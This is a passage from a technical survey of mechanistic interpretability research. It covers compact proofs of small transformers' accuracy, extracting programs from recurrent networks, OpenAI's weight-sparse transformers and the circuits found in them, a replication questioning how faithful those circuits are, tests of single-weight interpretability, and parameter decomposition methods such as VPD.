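Ablation tests a network only on particular inputs with particular replacements, while a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using an understanding of a network's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any such understanding, but a good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still gives a high bound.

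"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers, each with 8,320 parameters, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16.8 million possible inputs. The network's one attention head copies the number it attends to, and it attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one. The table gives results for some of the paper's 102 proof strategies, averaged over all 151 networks.

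| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention matrices more cheaply | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second strategy relies on the fact that if one of these networks is correct on a certain set of simpler sequences, it must also be correct on the more varied sequence that contains their numbers. This made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

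Most of that loss comes from parts of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. A valid proof has to assume that these parts cause the largest possible error. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they add up to about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. If the proof overstates the error tenfold at every layer, it overstates it a thousandfold after three layers.

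Gross and colleagues had trouble bounding the error from simplifying a single attention head. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several others, and one simple pattern dominates it, about 620 times larger than the next. Simplifying the product directly left only a small error. When they simplified each factor separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, proofs of this kind may fail for a deep network even after people have understood its main algorithm. Yip and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. The best error bounds they could prove quickly were 48–70%, while the actual errors were 3–5%.

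A failed proof can help identify networks that an explanation doesn't fit. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. When Wu's team turned one of these explanations into a proof, it gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input, but the bound was 0% for roughly half. Many of those turned out to work differently from the explanation. Ablation-style experiments had been much worse at detecting such mismatches, since they gave similar results even on a network that the older explanation couldn't fit. A bound of 0% doesn't refute an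 explanation, though, because the proof itself may be too weak.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, an added network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting proofs gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims only to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input persists when that input changes slightly. Its guarantees become looser as models get wider, with a gap of 30 percentage points in a layer of GPT-2.

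### Replacing the network with a program

An ordinary computer program that does exactly what a network does would be easier to check than the network's weights. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, an automated method for converting small recurrent networks into such programs. These networks read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory. MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, rewrites its weights in a simpler but equivalent form, and looks for clusters in the memory states. It treats the clusters as integers if they form a grid, or as bits if their number is a power of two. It then searches for a short formula that links each state to the next.

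For binary addition, the memory had four clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the carry bit. The resulting Python program used the carrying method taught in school. The researchers then used a program verifier to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. All the tasks involved short lists of bits or integers, and the researchers had already excluded tasks their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Fourteen of the 32 programs only copy or add up numbers from the list. MIPS failed to extract a program for finding the largest number so far or checking whether parentheses balance. It succeeded for addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. In some failures the memory states were too noisy to convert into exact integers, and in others the network stored information as continuous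 quantities.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks a proposed symbolic program against a transformer circuit instead of generating one. It uses a logic solver to search for an input, within a stated range, on which the circuit and the program make different decisions. The solver either returns such a counterexample or proves that none exists in that range. This works for specific claims about circuits, and the paper explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

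### Why these networks were readable

An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 35,000 times the size of the modular-addition network. The addition network also has so few possible inputs that researchers could check an explanation against all of them, which is impossible for a language model.

Each of these small networks also does only one task. Once Nanda and colleagues had explained how their network did addition, they could treat whatever remained as noise. In a language model, whatever one explanation leaves out may be the mechanism for something else. Single weights in language models seldom have a simple role. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used an automated test to look for short descriptions of single weights that reliably held up on new text. They found such descriptions for only 0.4% of sampled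 weights in an ordinary 70-million-parameter language model, compared with 15% of the nonzero weights in a model trained to be sparse.

Most importantly, the researchers already knew what a correct answer was. Mathematicians have long used waves to study modular arithmetic, so a Fourier transform was a natural thing to try. Even so, the first reading took a lot of manual work and left the MLP unexplained, and two teams disagreed about the group networks. Most of what a language model does has no formula for the right output. A proof could still bound the model's loss on a fixed collection of text, but proving that the model gives good advice would require an exact definition of good advice.

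Retraining a small network also takes little compute. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, each in about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and found by comparing them that their explanation fit many but not all. Training a frontier model 151 times would be prohibitively expensive, so an explanation of one usually has to rely on evidence from that model alone.

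## Training experiments: language models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed weights during training, rather than pruning them from a finished network, so that the network had to learn a computation that works with few connections. Their models predict the next token of Python code, and in the sparsest ones about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

### Training under a limit

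An ordinary training step adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After each step, Gao and colleagues kept a limited number of weights in each matrix, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero. If the limit were two and a matrix held 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the last two would become zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough to replace one of those kept. The limit starts high and falls over the first half of training, which helps the model reach a lower loss.

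Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. Their activations are also sparse, though much less so than the weights. At most points in the network, only the largest quarter of the values pass to the next step. The team also added one dense matrix, a table of how likely each token is to follow any other. The table has about four million entries, but their meaning is easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't have to store the same statistics.

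The training text was unusually easy. It consisted of 35 billion tokens of Python written by earlier OpenAI models, including 10 billion from code the team had deliberately made simple and repetitive. Simple text may have made the circuits simpler too, but the team didn't test how much.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The team wrote 20 small tasks in which the preceding code determines which of two continuations is right. One task is to close a string with the correct kind of quotation mark, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

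For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average activation. Like Zhang's later search for image classes, theirs gave each node an adjustable score and penalized the number of nodes kept. The score turns a node on or off, and since an on-off switch has no useful slope to follow, the search used the slope of a smooth curve instead. They ran the search 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task.

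To compare models fairly, the researchers adjusted each circuit to the same task loss, 0.15. A circuit with that loss typically gives the right token a probability of 86%, so it may leave out whatever makes the full model more confident. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

### The circuit that closes a quotation

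The simplest circuit the team described closes Python strings, which must end with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened them. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. The model containing it has 118 million parameters, including those set to zero, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains the algorithm in words. One channel of the residual stream is active at single quotes and another at double quotes. If we call these activations $s$ and $d$, two neurons in the first MLP compute, in simplified form,

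$$\text{detector}=s+d,\qquad \text{classifier}=d-s.$$

The detector is positive at any opening quote. The classifier is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. Ten layers later, when the string is about to end, an attention head uses the detector to attend to the opening quote and copies the classifier's value from there to the current position. A positive value raises the score of a double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

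This circuit does the task on its own, and deleting its few edges from the full model makes the model fail. One of its nodes also has a clear meaning outside the task. On ordinary code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this node because its meaning was clear, and that other nodes are less clear.

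The explanation simplifies slightly by treating the query, the half of the attention calculation that comes from the current position, as a constant. When the team made the query constant on all text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. So the variation in the query helps the model predict text in some way that the explanation doesn't cover.

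Closing quotes uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's main parts to the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, so someone who understands this circuit completely has still read less than a quarter of the weights attached to its main parts.

### The bracket counter and its mistakes

Python lists can contain other lists, so a model writing one must determine whether to close it with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues traced how a model with 475 million parameters, including the zeros, does this. Opening brackets activate a few channels. An attention head in an early layer averages this signal over all the preceding tokens and writes the result to a single channel, whose value indicates the nesting depth. Two layers later, a second head converts the depth into a yes-or-no signal for a double bracket.

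Averaging can miscount brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the second head's cutoff is 0.15. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the model closes the list with one bracket. Two in ten tokens give 0.2, so it closes with two. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model closes the nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat.

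The team predicted this error from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. When they made a nested list long enough, the model closed it with a single bracket, and the error varied with the activation of the depth channel. They also predicted the opposite error, because unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list raise the average. One such comment made the model close the list with two brackets. Long lists also caused the first error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average too.

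These predictions are the best evidence in the study because they concern the intact model on inputs that the team didn't use to find the circuit. The explanation is less complete than the one for quotes. It covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network, but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in the pruned circuit, which have another 1,217 edges. The team argued that these omitted parts mostly amplify a signal that is already present. To check, they replaced the parts with simple linear functions, which avoided about four-fifths of the damage caused by deleting them.

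A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a later head uses that copy to find the definition and copies the type from it. The circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges. The team describes it as partly interpretable, and doubts that anyone could work out this circuit or the bracket counter from the weights without examples of the task.

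### Why a wider model is easier to read

For a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider without changing the number of nonzero weights improves this trade-off, so a wider model can predict as well as a narrower one and have simpler circuits.

The two-feature network from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows how this can happen. With a single neuron, it uses four weights, and the features partly cancel when both are present. With two neurons, where $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$, it still needs only four nonzero weights, two in and two out, and the features don't interfere. The wider network has four additional weights, but they are all zero. A limit on nonzero weights therefore doesn't discourage giving each feature its own neuron, provided the network has enough neurons.

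Real models fall short of this, and Gao and colleagues suspect that theirs may be too narrow. These models are only thousands of channels wide, whereas sparse autoencoders for large models have dictionaries of millions of features. More training improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

A node can also be hard to describe even if it responds to only one thing. The depth channel in the bracket counter takes one value outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list, so a label like "inside a list" is incomplete. The team tried restricting every node in a circuit to two values, and this often worked. But the restriction worked better in models with more nonzero weights, the reverse of the pattern for circuit size.

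### What it costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is mostly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a block of mostly zeros takes as long as a full one. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on the circuits that can handle scattered weights. Training has further overhead because the usual method keeps running averages for every position in a matrix, including the zeros.

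Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not to close it. Even a chip designed for the purpose would need extra wiring to send each scattered weight to the right place. In a post announcing the work, Gao says it is unlikely that anyone will ever train a frontier model this way. The researchers aim to produce a fully interpreted model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3 (OpenAI's leading model in 2020). Researchers could then use it to learn what to look for in other models.

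That aim is still distant. The team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At the team's pace, 100 researchers would need 44 years to read ten million weights. The circuits for harder behavior will also have many more than nine edges. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the post that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

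### Bridges to dense models

One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' residual streams at each layer. Training rewards accurate translation and hybrids that still predict well. In one such hybrid, the dense model runs the first three layers, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the rest.

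A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change for the dense model. Suppose the channel's activation is $a$ on a double-quoted string and $a'$ on the same string with single quotes. The change to the dense model's residual stream is

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,(a'-a)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

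The team tested two channels with four-layer models. One indicated the type of quote, and changing it made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The other indicated whether the current line began with a word such as `if` or `while` and so should end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

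So the dense model uses similar information at a similar depth, but it may compute that information differently. Two hand-picked channels are also too few to show how often the translation works. The two kinds of model have losses on individual tokens that agree about as well as those of two dense models with different random seeds, which is some indirect evidence that they are alike.

A related method makes an existing model's attention sparser but leaves its weights dense. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2's circuits before and after this additional training and finds an overlap of about 40–50%. The training reorganized the computation as well as trimming it, which may make the new model easier to read. But a description of the new circuits only partly describes the original ones.

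### A replication with worrying results

A search that rewards small circuits can find one that the model doesn't use, even if the circuit looks convincing, as Gao's do. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

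Drori then tested the search on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase like "when Rita went home," and predicts "she", or "he" if the name is Leo. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. No story follows this rule, so training would not have taught it to the model. The search still found a circuit that got more than 95% of the answers right, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task.

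The search can do this because choosing nodes is a kind of training. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some of those subsets will do things that the whole network never does. Earlier researchers found subsets of untrained networks, with random weights, that performed well on image tasks. Part of Drori's nonsense circuit may be real, since the model has to distinguish female names from other names. But the link from female names to the word "when" came from the search.

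Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the phrase to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only channels that were active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens, so copying from every token amounted to copying from the name. An explanation based on the pruned circuit therefore omits the step in which the full model locates the name.

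Some nodes behaved differently in a circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node was negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences, which made it look like a question detector. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. A node's activation is a sum of many inputs, so removing most of them can leave a signal that the removed inputs had canceled.

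The most serious problem was that many circuits failed on new kinds of input. Drori's second task used sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". In the examples that guided the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the first name's gender or by the shortcut of taking the opposite of the second's. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model still gave the right word an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right word a probability near zero when the genders matched, which means they relied on the shortcut.

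### The normalization loophole

Part of the trouble comes from normalization, the rescaling step whose effect Zhang had to cap in vision transformers. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favors the right answer, and the whole stream has size 10. After rescaling, the signal is $5/10=0.5$. If we remove 45 of these nodes and most of the rest of the network, the stream might shrink to size 1. The remaining five nodes add 0.5, so the rescaled signal is still $0.5/1=0.5$. These five nodes therefore appear to account for the whole signal, although they supply only a tenth of it in the full model.

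Drori closed the loophole by recording the scaling factors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized more like the full model in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Drori thinks fixing the scale is right in principle but doesn't solve the whole problem.

The ablation method also affects circuit size. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later regretted it. Setting them to their average values, as Gao's team had done, gave a circuit of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. That is a lot for choosing between "he" and "she", but the larger circuits may be more faithful. Drori recommends finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

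One candidate measure is causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value the node takes on ordinary text should work equally well. If it treats two activations as having the same meaning, swapping them should change nothing. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass this test, and that meeting the first requirement alone was much harder than working with averages. A researcher who commented on Drori's post suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

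The critique applies to the search for circuits, and Drori says it has little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. It doesn't undermine the bracket predictions either, because Gao's team tested those on the full model. It does weaken the sixteenfold figure, because both sets of circuits in the comparison came from the same kind of search, and nobody has shown that the ratio would hold under a stricter one.

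### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided these problems by testing individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They asked when each weight matters across all kinds of text, rather than on one task. They took weights from the MLPs of four models: Gao's sparse Python model, Drori's sparse model and its dense counterpart, and the ordinary dense model Pythia-70m.

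To describe a weight, the researchers set it to zero and measured how much the prediction changed at each position in a body of text. They showed a language model the places with the largest changes, with eight tokens of context on each side. This language model wrote 100 short Python functions for each weight, each testing a yes-or-no condition at any position, such as whether the current token is `import` or `from`. The best function became the weight's description.

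To score a description $f$, the researchers compared four losses: $L_0$ for the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ with the weight present only where the description says yes, and $L_{\neg f}$ with the weight present only where it says no. Then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},$$

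$$\text{score}=\min(\text{recovery},\,1-\text{inverse}).$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the described positions leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes the description "always", which would otherwise pass with a recovery of 1.

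A description can also pass because it happens to fit the text it came from, so the researchers scored each one again on ten separate samples of new text. They called a weight robustly interpretable only if its average score passed and was reliably above what an uninformative description would get. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed each version of the test.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust, ten new samples |
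|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Stricter testing reduced every figure, but the dense models' figures fell most. Real differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia, where the rest depended on which text the researchers used.

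Higher rates have also been reported. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier abstract of the same study, gives 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones, based on one new sample. The later version's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches no column in the table. The rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching between four of them changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four networks.

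The weight descriptions can reveal more than a label for the whole neuron. One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these are specific to one kind of number, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speaking. Some of its weights raise its activation on words like "whispered" and "shouted", but others lower it on "thought" and "believed", or respond to commas and periods. The neuron's activations alone show only the total of these contributions.

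### The unexplained majority

Even in Gao's model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Some of them probably have a simple role that the test's descriptions can't express, because the descriptions are short functions of nearby tokens and can't refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase is about a person. The format of the description can greatly change a weight's score. For a weight in the quote-closing circuit that keeps the model from closing a string too early, the best description that could use only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83 for the same weight.

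Other weights have effects too small to measure individually. The speech-verb neuron has 86 nonzero inputs, and 66 of them had effects below the noise level, though these could together add up to a large effect. Weights with large effects are easier to explain, and about a quarter of them were robustly interpretable in the sparse models. Dense models have hardly any such weights because they spread the same work across many more weights. This accounts for part of the gap between sparse and dense models.

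The remaining weights may have no short description in any language. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can't say how many of the failures belong in this group. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because its description covers when the weight matters but not what it does.

They also point out that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest are explained, then 99.15% of all weights are explained. This figure is misleading because all of the model's behavior comes from the nonzero 1%, and 85% of those weights are unexplained.

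### Later and larger models

The largest related experiment in the year after Gao's study was probably Sheng and Fu's (2026), reported in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained models with 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, with between 25% and 90% of the weights set to zero. Even the sparsest model had about 42 million nonzero weights. But the models learned only nine kinds of proof and were much less sparse than Gao's, which had 99.9% of their weights set to zero, so the experiment doesn't show that a general language model of this size would be readable.

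Sheng and Fu's comparison of a dense model with a 75% sparse one shows how much a circuit depends on the method used to find it. The connections in the two models' circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random sets would. The attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule selected the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

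Some of their circuits did identify parts that the model uses to combine rules. They compared the circuits for proofs that combine two rules with the circuits for each rule alone, then ablated the parts found only in the combined circuits. This made the sparse model worse at combined proofs, but it still handled the single rules about as well as before.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. Their five-layer language model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but only the eight most active ones at each position contribute to the output. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model identified where it was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Here too, extra width made up for the restriction. According to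 their fitted curve, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 does not increase the loss if the MLP is made 2.3 times as wide.

Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits. Predicting "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" took 11 neurons, including some for hunger and some for verbs. In 14 of 15 other examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for its prediction, and the median was 12. But each circuit explains only one prediction, and they found the circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, the kind of ablation that Drori came to distrust. The model also kept 20% of its original probability for "eat" without that circuit, so the circuit was not the only route to the answer.

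A circuit with few neurons can still have many weights to read. Each neuron in this model has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, nearly all nonzero, so a 12-neuron circuit has about 6,000 weights. When the team trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron became a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons. This gives some idea of how much the sparse neurons had already separated, and how far a dense network would have to expand to do the same.

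Research on efficiency may reduce the computation that sparse models need. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, wrote software that lets graphics processors take advantage of scattered zeros in MLP layers. They wanted to make language models more efficient rather than readable, but training sparse models for interpretability involves the same hardware problem. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both the extra computation and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved. Dense models take far less computation to train and already exist in large numbers, which is a strong reason to look for sparse structure inside them instead.

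## Splitting a trained model's weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition rewrites each weight matrix of an ordinary dense network as a sum of simpler matrices. It looks for a sum in which the network needs only a few of the parts for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. The approach assumes that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs. Goodfire gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. Deleting this fact from the weights should not change the output on a prompt that doesn't depend on it.

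### A matrix as a sum of parts

The simplest kind of matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Every matrix is a sum of these, for example

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each part, or subcomponent, uses its row to turn the input into a single number, then multiplies its column by that number to give the output. On the input (1, 1), the first row gives 2, so the first part outputs (4, 4). The second row gives 0, so the second part outputs (0, 0). On the input (1, −1), the first part outputs (0, 0) and the second outputs (2, −2).

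If the network only ever sends multiples of these two inputs to this matrix, each input needs just one part. Another exact way to split the matrix is by its columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now both inputs need both parts. The matrix can be split exactly in infinitely many ways, and we can't choose among them from the matrix alone. The choice depends on which activations reach the matrix and how later layers use the result.

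A matrix can also have more useful parts than its rank. In the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores two features in one hidden neuron, the output weights form a single column, (1, −1), which is a rank-one matrix. We can still split it into (1, 0) and (0, −1), one part for each feature. If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, the second part sends −0.8 to the second output. ReLU turns this into zero, so removing all or half of the second part doesn't change the output. A decomposition can therefore separate features that share a neuron.

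### Four requirements

The latest method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), finds the parts by gradient descent. Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements on the parts, each with its own penalty in the training loss.

The parts must add up to the original weights. VPD penalizes the squared difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and keeps any remaining difference as an extra part so that the total is exact.

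The network should need few parts at any one token. A second network, trained at the same time, takes the original model's activations and gives each subcomponent $c$ a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the output depends on the subcomponent at this token, and 0 means that anyone could remove it without effect. The penalty is

$$\sum_c g_c^{\,p},$$

where $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a plain count of the parts in use.

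The output must stay the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is missing. To test this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1,$$

and runs the model with the masked parts. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The penalty is the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's. Without it, the second network could call everything unimportant. Without the penalty on importance, it could call everything important.

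Finally, each part should be simple. Subcomponents are partly simple by construction because each has rank one, but a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated functions. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens at which a part matters. For a part that matters at $s$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is about $s\log_2(1+s)$. One part that matters at 500 tokens adds a penalty of 4,484, while two parts that matter at 250 tokens each add a total of 3,986. The penalty on importance alone would be the same in both cases.

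### Why the combination matters

Removing all the unneeded parts at once is a much weaker test than removing them in any combination. Suppose one part raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both has no effect, so the weaker test would let a researcher call both unneeded. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both are needed under the stricter test.

A decomposition can also pass the weaker test without reflecting how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate part for every training example. Each part produces the right output for its own example and is marked as unimportant for all the others. The output is correct when all the other parts are removed, but the decomposition is only a lookup table. It fails the stricter test because some of the other parts stay on and change the output.

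Passing the stricter test would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's answer to one prompt and another set explains its answer to a second, a model containing both sets should still answer both prompts correctly. Researchers could then build an explanation of the whole network from explanations of single predictions.

Nobody can test every combination, because there are more than $10^{2900}$ ways to choose which of nearly 10,000 unneeded parts to remove, even without partial removals. Random sampling covers typical combinations but can miss the harmful ones. Suppose 100 unneeded parts each shift a score by 0.1, half up and half down. Giving every part a random strength typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that lower the score raises it by 5. VPD therefore also uses adversarial ablation, in which an optimizer searches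 for the strengths that do the most damage.

### From APD to VPD

The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested it on three toy models with known mechanisms. One model computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread single functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

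Each APD component was a full set of weights for the network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It then kept the few components with the largest estimates and trained them to reproduce that output. A further penalty pushed the components toward low rank to keep them simple.

APD was impractical for much larger networks. Splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 such components would take 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out that APD also worked only if researchers guessed roughly how many components each input would need, and that it relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

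Their replacement, SPD, addressed all three problems. Its subcomponents were rank-one and each confined to a single matrix, so they took far less memory. It learned the importance of each subcomponent instead of fixing the number in advance, and tested importance by removing random amounts of the subcomponents instead of using gradients. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones on which APD had failed in practice.

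That paper tested SPD only on toy models. When the team tried random ablation on language models, an adversary could find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that made the predictions worse than random guessing. VPD added the adversary to training, along with the penalty on frequently used parts.

### A language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues published VPD in May 2026. They trained a four-layer transformer on a large collection of general text. Each layer has six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, and the whole model has 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million of those parameters.

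VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 live ones, defined as those with an average importance above one in a million. The network uses about 205 of these, or 2%, at a typical token. The first and last layers have about 3,500 live subcomponents each, while the second has only 848. Doubling or quadrupling the starting number hardly changes how many the method ends up using.

Many of the subcomponents have recognizable roles. In the second layer's attention, one responds to words like "and" and "but", another to the word "it", and a third to words that indicate a point in time, such as "December" and "2002". The team used a language model to label each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents in about eight words, based on up to 30 passages where that subcomponent mattered. These labels help readers navigate the subcomponents but are not always right. For example, two subcomponents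 respond just after the first token of a text, but their labels missed this.

### Attention that spans several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. VPD can find computations that involve several heads, because a subcomponent of an attention matrix covers all the heads in its layer.

The score that determines how strongly position $t$ attends to position $s$ comes from multiplying a query by a key. Splitting both matrices into subcomponents turns the score into a sum over pairs:

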